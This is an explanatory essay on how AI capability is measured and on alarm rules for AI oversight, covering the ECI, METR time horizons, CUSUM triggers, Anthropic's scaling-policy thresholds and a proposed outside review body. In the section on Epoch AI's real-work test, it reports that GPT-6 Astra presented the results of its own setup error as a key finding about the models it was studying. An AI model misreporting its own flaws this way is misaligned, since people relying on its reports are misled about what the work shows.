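A measure of AI progress needs to be both stable and valid. It is stable if ten points gained in 2026 represent as much improvement as ten points gained in 2024. It is valid if it tracks what people care about, such as whether a model can do a job or break into a network. Pretraining loss on a fixed text is fairly stable, but it did not reflect most of what OpenAI's models gained in 2024 and 2025. Newer versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are more valid because they test work closer to what customers want, but the size of a point changes from one version to the next.

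Comparing measures with one another can reveal an unstable unit, because measures whose units change size differently will increasingly disagree. Testing whether the measures are valid requires comparing them with actual work.

### When each measure speeds up

Progress on most capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the six months after its data ended. Two separate straight lines, with a steeper one for reasoning models, gave the best forecasts for three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several upward-bending curves did about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate.

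On the fourth measure, an index built from the machine-learning problems of WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply only in February 2026. Techkoll reports that the loss has since fallen four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how METR fits the trend, and that METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index.

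| Measure | When reasoning models arrived | During 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Rises about twice as fast from April 2024 | No break to match the one in loss |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling time falls from about 7 months to about 3.5 | Doubling time of 3.6 months in November |
| Mathematics index | Speeds up | Study ended in April |
| WeirdML V2 index | No change | Study ended in April |
| OpenAI's loss (13 models) | Nearly flat | Falls 4 to 10 times as fast from February |
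| Anthropic's loss | Keeps falling | Seems to fall faster, but less clearly than OpenAI's |

The 3.5-month figure comes from *METR Time Horizons*, which notes that it means roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. The ECI may yet show a second acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, but one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

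These series also cover different companies. The ECI frontier follows whichever developer is ahead, while the loss record covers only OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer breaks the ECI down by developer and finds that the 2024 acceleration came only from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and then took the lead.

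Many observers credit the later acceleration to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suspects instead that it came from Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If the whole frontier had sped up twice, it would now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and the ECI shows no increase close to that. The data for each company are sparse, so the timing of these breaks is approximate.

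### Converting ECI points into hours

The table below uses later models to check Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Its values come from earlier sections, except the ECI of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which comes from the October newsletter in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The table assumes a 40-hour working week and that the index scores quoted earlier for GPT-4o (127) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (140) are ECI values.

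| From | To | ECI gain | Growth in time horizon | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 12-fold | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 10 | 3.6-fold | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | 19 | about 11-fold | 5.4 |

The last row is the best test of the rule, because Epoch AI stated it before GPT-6 Astra existed. Given GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes, the rule predicts about 50 hours for Astra. METR's result was about a working week, which is close given the margins of error on both scales.

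The first row shows fewer ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. This fits Fithian's finding that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so doublings in that range should require fewer points. The number of ECI points per doubling appears to have been steady since early 2025, though three pairs of models are not enough to prove this.

However, Astra's ECI value has changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By October 23 the values were 169 and 166. New test results or a refit could explain the change. The rule predicts a horizon of 33 hours with Astra at 166 and 50 hours with Astra at 169. Both predictions are compatible with METR's result, so the check can't detect an error of that size.

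### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Any two measures that rise over time will correlate strongly, even if they have little else in common. The 0.93 correlation between Zhu's scale and the ECI is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, both for this reason and because the two share much of their data. Epoch AI's mathematics index and the ECI also both use results from Epoch AI's own benchmark collection. METR's tasks are separate, but METR tests many of the same models.

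Shared tasks and models lead to shared errors. Suppose two measures each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

Averaging two measures cuts the error by 29% if their errors are unrelated. If the errors correlate at 0.8, averaging cuts the error by only 5%, so the second measure adds very little.

Epoch AI warns that its three measures that show acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. The three measures may therefore agree because they all reflect the same kind of training. Progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

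Loss shares no tasks with the other measures, so its disagreement with them is informative. Between GPT-4o and o3, released eleven months apart, the capability score that Lorica quotes rose by 22 points and METR's horizon grew about 24-fold, while loss hardly changed. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, released thirteen months apart, the ECI rose by 19 points and the horizon grew about 11-fold, while OpenAI's loss fell steeply. So OpenAI's models gained about as much measured ability when loss was flat as when it was falling fast.

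Kaplan says that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, while the ECI reflects the finished model, so neither pattern means that either measure is wrong.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees, not even the two models in the title, which top the ECI.

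In an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much context as a new hire. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff then checked the work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's.

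*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements for Epoch AI's tasks on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task to a model that met all the requirements, but it would have rejected or sent back every piece of work these models produced. Hong and colleagues caution that 65% does not mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest.

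Some of the failures were errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its own setup. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

Counting work as acceptable only if it meets every requirement can hide a lot of improvement. Suppose a task has 20 independent requirements. A model that meets each one 65% of the time would almost never meet all 20. At 95% it would succeed on 36% of attempts, and at 99% on 82%. The share of acceptable work could therefore stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, so the share of requirements met is worth publishing too.

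Epoch AI also removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work. Dropping it is a small rebasing that lowers the average score and leaves out the clearest case of progress.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR (2026) compared automated scores on SWE-bench Verified with the judgment of people who maintain the software. Four active maintainers from three projects, which The Decoder identifies as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. For each change, they decided hypothetically whether to accept it or request revisions. If they requested revisions, they gave the main reason: the code did not do its job, broke something else, or was of poor quality.

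Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them judge 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval, for example, scores 50%. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Allowing for chance alone, that model's adjusted score could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%.

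The maintainers' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores, according to daily.dev's summary of METR's findings. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

If maintainers always rejected the same share of passing code, such as half, the benchmark would overstate every model's usefulness by the same factor, and comparisons between old and new models would still hold. METR found some signs that maintainer approval improves more slowly than automated scores, though it considers this result weaker. If the result holds up, the benchmark also overstates how fast models are improving.

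### Two readings of the gap

One explanation is that benchmarks overstate how much useful work models can do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review three benchmarks of paid digital work and expect models to become more useful in practice as scores rise. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that a model could do a whole job.

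Models do much worse when they have to define the problem themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which recent frontier models had to invent a training method as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covers a single invention, so the percentage is weak evidence about other research.

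Once a score matters to customers or investors, developers have a reason to train for the test, and the score can rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Epoch AI lists this among the limitations of the ECI and sees some evidence that open-weight developers train for the test more aggressively. Lorica, summarizing Anthropic's argument, notes that a limit on loss would lead companies to try to get more out of reinforcement learning. Capability would then rise while loss stayed within the limit, making loss a worse guide to capability.

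The other explanation is that tests of real work are small and lag behind what models can do with practiced users and suitable tools. Epoch AI's October test had 11 tasks from one employer. If a model's scores typically varied by 25 points from task to task, its average would be uncertain by about 15 points either way. The code study judged only first submissions, though human contributors normally revise their code after review.

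Studies of working developers have also become harder to conduct as AI has improved. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers in early 2025 but more recent models sped them up. The follow-up trial probably underestimated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time per task hard to interpret.

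Scores on difficult work can also rise fast. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. The best score rose from 12% at the benchmark's launch on November 1 to 19.3% by November 26. Safety filters lowered some models' scores by blocking tasks, for instance in biology. Those scores are fair for a customer who wants the work done, but they understate what the models could do without the filters.

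Both explanations probably account for part of the gap. More practiced users might have caught GPT-6 Astra's token error, but the model made the error and then misread the result on its own. The developers in METR's trial, however, held back the tasks where AI helps most, and no benchmark forced them to do so.

Two experiments could show how much each explanation contributes. METR could return the maintainers' comments to the models and have the maintainers review the revised code. If approval rose close to the human level, the lack of a second attempt would explain most of the original gap. Epoch AI could keep the October tasks, wait a year, and run the same version of GPT-6 Astra on them with whatever tools and instructions its staff had learned to use by then. Any improvement would come from better use of the model.

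If models did much worse on new coding or office tasks than on existing ones of equal difficulty, that would suggest that developers had trained for the existing ones. Epoch AI made a similar comparison using the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old and well known to the models, and a sequel released this year. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest level and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest level is easier, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the model's skill clearly doesn't come only from knowing the old game.

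To find out whether benchmarks exaggerate total progress, evaluators would have to run models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 on the same set of work tasks, including tasks the newest models have mastered. They could then fit a curve relating the older models' ECI values to their task scores and check whether it predicts the newer models' task scores. If the newer models consistently scored below the prediction, benchmark scores would be growing faster than the ability to do the work.

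## Alarms that respond to cumulative change

An alarm is a rule, set in advance, that someone must act once a measure has changed by a given amount. The change can be measured in any of the units described above. Alarms differ mainly in what they compare. A step alarm compares each new model with the one before it. A cumulative-change alarm compares each new model with a fixed reference, such as the model that officials had in mind when they chose their safeguards. A rate alarm compares the improvement over a period with the improvement expected over that period.

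Suppose each release gains 4 points on an index, and officials have set a step alarm at 5 points and a cumulative-change alarm at 15.

| Release | Gain over previous model | Step alarm (5) | Gain over reference | Cumulative-change alarm (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Silent | 4 | Silent |
| 2 | 4 | Silent | 8 | Silent |
| 3 | 4 | Silent | 12 | Silent |
| 4 | 4 | Silent | 16 | Fires |

The step alarm would still be silent after 25 releases and 100 points. A developer could also keep it silent on purpose by splitting a 12-point advance into three releases. Splitting doesn't affect a cumulative-change alarm, which depends only on the distance from the reference. A step alarm is still useful for catching a sudden jump that deserves extra testing before release.

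Officials can make the fourth model the new reference once they have checked their safeguards against it. If they move the reference merely because a year has passed, the result is a shifting baseline, and slow change goes unnoticed again.

### Adding up small excesses

One month's gain slightly above normal proves little, but a run of such months may mean that progress has sped up. Factories have the same problem when a machine drifts slowly out of adjustment. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a solution, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

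S_now = max(0, S_before + observed gain − allowed gain).

The alarm fires when the sum, S, reaches a chosen limit. Suppose the allowed gain is 1.5 points a month, models gain 3, and the limit is 6. S then grows by the extra 1.5 points each month and reaches 6 in month four.

The zero in the formula stops a slow year from building up a negative sum that a later speed-up would first have to cancel. It also makes S equal to the largest total excess over the allowance, counted from any earlier date, so nobody needs to know when the speed-up began.

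CUSUM can't replace a cumulative-change alarm. If models gain exactly 1.5 points every month, its sum stays at zero even though they gain 18 points a year. An office needs the total to check whether its old safety decision still holds, and the rate to check whether its plans allow enough time.

### False alarms, delay and uneven releases

A lower limit gives earlier warnings but more false ones. The table below shows this tradeoff when the ECI rises at its usual pace of 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month, and the allowance is 1.5. The figures come from a standard approximation for CUSUM rules, on the assumption that monthly gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points.

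| Limit | Average time to a false alarm at the usual pace | Average delay if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 15 months | 5 months |
| 6 points | 29 months | 7 months |
| 10 points | 7 years | 12 months |

The right limit depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only starts a review, one false alarm every two or three years is acceptable in exchange for learning within seven months that the pace has doubled. The same limit would be hard to defend if the alarm stopped a company from selling a model.

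Uneven release dates can also set off a false alarm. Suppose no new leading model appears for five months, and one then arrives in the sixth with a gain of 9 points, an average of exactly 1.5 points a month. A rule that updates monthly records zero for five months and then 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 points, which is over the limit of 6. Subtracting 1.5 points for every month since the last leading model instead gives 9 − 9 = 0 and no alarm.

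The drawback of this correction is that the alarm can fire only when a model is released, by which time the technology may be old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions two other models, covered in the company's August risk report, that Anthropic has no plans to release. An alarm based on public models would miss them.

### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested a rate alarm on simulated data, so they knew when progress sped up. The simulated models' capability rises by about 0.55 units a year until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and faster after that. In a typical run, 600 models appear over ten years, and each takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers dropped scores too close to 0% or 100%, estimated capability from the rest with the Rosetta Stone method, and fitted two straight lines to the leading models, with the date of the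 bend also fitted from the data. They counted an acceleration if the later line was steeper than the earlier one by more than a set ratio.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled pace within two to three months when every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time, but detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

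But the method also found acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories that had none. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. One likely reason is that the program chooses the date of the bend, so it can often find one in random variation. If there were a 10% chance that progress had really accelerated, and the method always detected real acceleration, a 38% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 23% of alarms were real.

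Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. They suggest that sequential testing, the branch of statistics to which CUSUM belongs, might do better. Their main text and appendix list somewhat different settings for the experiments, so the published code is a better starting point for repeating them.

On real data, the method found the April 2024 acceleration described earlier. But the slope after that date was 1.95 times the slope before it, below the threshold of 2, so the alarm would not have gone off during the clearest acceleration on record.

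### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI models that automate AI research. Under the April 2026 wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

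Anthropic used to check for this with automated research tasks whose pass marks corresponded to hours of human work. In one task, a model had to make low-level code run faster, and a 300-fold speed-up counted as 40 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. Anthropic wrote in that model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that the suite no longer provided evidence that models were below the threshold. By September, Anthropic had stopped running these tasks.

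The same card introduced a rate alarm based on the method of Ho and colleagues. It uses the Anthropic ECI (AECI), an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the internal and public benchmarks, so AECI values aren't comparable with public ones. Anthropic took each model's best setting, kept only models that advanced its own frontier, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, using a different earlier model each time as the point where the slope changes.

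The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. This wide range is unsurprising because the later line is based on very few models and most benchmarks were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic also checked how the ratio changed when it left out groups of benchmarks or models, and reran the analysis as of each past release date. It still named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

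Outside analysts also noticed the jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* asked whether the jump was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

Anthropic had said that its index could rule out an AI-driven acceleration but could not prove one. Since the index did show a bend, somebody had to find the cause. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress:

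- Staff who made the advances said in interviews that the models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, though it gave outside reviewers more detail.
- The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so at most it implicates earlier models. This is correct, but it also means that the alarm will always be at least one generation late.
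- Technical staff reported a productivity gain of about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this sped up overall progress less than twofold, because research also needs computing power, and that a doubling would take a gain roughly ten times as large. METR later suspected that the fourfold figure was itself too high.
- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries shrank when Anthropic looked into them. It admitted that checking only the positive reports could bias this result.

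Experience from daily use mattered more than any of these reasons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic said that the basis for this judgment was hard to make clear to outsiders, and that it was less confident than for any earlier model.

The table shows values from two later system cards.

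| Card | Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview (best version) | 158.91 | 156.19 to 162.84 |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 157.32 to 165.39 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. In June, Anthropic argued that a compounding acceleration would have carried it even further above the line. The September card concluded that the April jump was a one-time event that had shifted the whole line upward.

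The point estimates fit that reading, but the intervals in the September card are 9 to 11 points wide and the step from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is only 2.5 points, so three months of such data can't rule out a faster pace. Using Mythos 5's score from the June card would shrink the step to 0.7 points, because Anthropic refits the index each time and had since lowered that score.

Treating a jump as a one-off also changes what later models have to exceed. If Anthropic compares them with the shifted line, the April jump no longer counts toward an alarm. A CUSUM rule would keep the excess in the running total, so a second, smaller jump could trigger the alarm. Anthropic still draws the old line in its charts, so readers can see the full distance from it.

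In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to that decision and wrote that such assessments ultimately come down to "vibes", though they usually lead to good decisions. METR (2026) had tested the model in September, before completing its broader estimate, and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

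Much of the dispute arises because the threshold doesn't specify how to treat uncertainty. An estimate of 1.9 is too low if the best estimate has to reach 2, but METR's range may well qualify if a substantial chance of exceeding 2 is enough. Anthropic could settle this by stating in advance how probable exceeding 2 must be before it acts.

Anthropic has published a number for the other half of the threshold, replacing its researchers. In its CoBench test, a model is given a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages, and must find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Scores can show how close models are getting to that mark, although nobody outside the company can run the test.

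### Triggers in company policies and law

Early company policies set numerical triggers for testing models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite kept the fourfold rule but extended the time limit to six months.

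These rules responded to cumulative change when companies counted from the last full assessment. If each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step comes close to Anthropic's fourfold limit, but the total reaches 3.4 times after three models and 5.1 times after four. The fifth model would pass DeepMind's sixfold limit. Outsiders couldn't check either rule because the companies did not disclose the compute figures.

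Newer policies rely more on fixed schedules and judgment. Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, the company publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to the summary *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Another summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, adds that Anthropic must discuss how the risks have changed if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. By September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework called for an assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and another for later versions with a material increase in performance. Neither "significantly more capable" nor a material increase is given a numerical threshold.

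The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must update a model's safety report when they have reason to think that its conclusions no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points between full assessments. Each company defines its own trigger points, for example by time or training compute, and the Code does not set how far apart they can be.

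The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold counts only raw compute, so it doesn't reflect better methods, though the European Commission may adjust it to allow for them.

### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed several times since October 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* preserves the original wording.

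| Policy version | What a model had to do |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two conditions, now as separate levels |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace |

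Raising the threshold from replacing one entry-level researcher to replacing the whole research staff is a large change. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Most respondents disagreed, and Anthropic suspected that the numbers would have dropped after a discussion. The model might therefore not have crossed the 2024 threshold either, but it was much closer to that threshold than to the one that replaced it.

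Version 3.1 took effect on April 2, 2026, five days before the Mythos Preview card applied it. Anthropic described the new definition as a minor clarification in response to readers that made no significant change of substance. According to the card, the threshold should count only acceleration caused by AI because hiring or extra computing power could also speed up progress without any feedback loop. That reasoning is sound for a threshold meant to detect such a loop. But the causal requirement decided the outcome in April, because the measured slope alone could have more than doubled. Critics would have less to object to if Anthropic had settled the definition before it had the model's results.

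The 2024 rewrite had already caused disputes about wording. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. A respondent said the policy already contained one. The critic also accused Anthropic of reinterpreting a limit in the policy as only an early-warning line after testing Claude 3 Opus. The respondent called this a difference in terminology. Both arguments would have been shorter if the policy had stated who must do what and by what date.

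Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model passes a threshold. Under version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy such a model only after putting the required safeguards in place and reassessing the model. If it couldn't do so immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the newer safety roadmap as publicly graded goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one can embarrass the company but doesn't stop a release.

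### A design for an outside body

A public agency or independent institute could run an alarm built mostly from existing parts. The table shows which parts already exist and which are new in this design.

| Part | Setting | Already exists | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | GPT-5 of August 2025, with an open-weight model as a reserve | Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI | Using it as the reference for an alarm |
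| Units | ECI and METR's time horizon | Both series | Reading them together |
| Total-change trigger | 15 ECI points or an eightfold longer horizon | Nothing with these units | Both trigger sizes |
| Rate trigger | CUSUM with 1.5 ECI points allowed a month and a limit of 6 | The CUSUM method; Ho and colleagues proposed sequential tests in general | The settings |
| Changes to the rules | A board independent of developers, with six months' notice | A California law requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their own safety frameworks within 30 days | The board and the notice period |
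| Revised data | Old and new values side by side | METR's practice in January 2026 | Rules for when a revision crosses a trigger |
| Duty after an alarm | A review of safeguards with a published result | The EU Code's six-month updates | A duty tied to measured change |

The two total-change triggers require about the same amount of progress if 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Both would have fired by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was released with a score 19 points above GPT-5's and a time horizon about 11 times as long. The rate trigger would probably not have fired. The sum is now between 2 and 3 points when calculated from only GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, though scores for the models in between could raise it. Officials would have learned that their 2025 assessments were out of date, even without clear evidence that progress was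 unusually fast.

Weeks after Claude Fable 5.1's release, Epoch AI revised its score from 164 to 166. The revision would have pushed the model past a trigger of 165, although the model had not changed. The body should therefore act if either the original or the revised score passes the trigger, and a later downward revision should not cancel a review that has begun.

Anthropic's June card is a useful but incomplete example of how to publish corrections. After finding that the speed of one research task depended on which processor a run got, the company retested ten models on fixed hardware and listed the old and new results together. Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42 to 61. But the April card had reported 52, so the table doesn't show every earlier value. A dated archive of each release would preserve them all.

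The board shouldn't be able to loosen a trigger once the measured value is close to it, for example within 5 points. A change made earlier would take effect only after the notice period, and the body would keep reporting the value under the old rule. Corrections to test scores could take effect at once, because they concern the facts, not how much change officials will accept.

The body would also need access to models before release. METR has shown that this can work. For its review of Mythos 5.1, it received ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic had earlier shared unpublished results from its own monitoring for acceleration. But these arrangements were voluntary, and for Mythos 5.2 Anthropic could review and edit METR's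 summary before both published it. An outside body running an alarm would need a right to the data and the final say over its own text.

An alarm should not automatically ban a model, because a false alarm would then do a lot of harm. Instead, the body should have to announce within a few days which trigger fired. Developers whose models had passed the trigger would then have, say, 60 days to repeat the safety tests behind their current safeguards and hand over the results. The body would publish whether those safeguards were still adequate, and restrictions would follow only if they were not. For a total-change alarm, it wouldn't matter whether people or AI had produced the improvement, since a model that can break into a network is equally dangerous in both cases. After a rate alarm, the body would also have to look for the cause, using the kinds of evidence that Anthropic collected in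 April. Without a law or contract, the body could publish its findings but could not make developers act on them.
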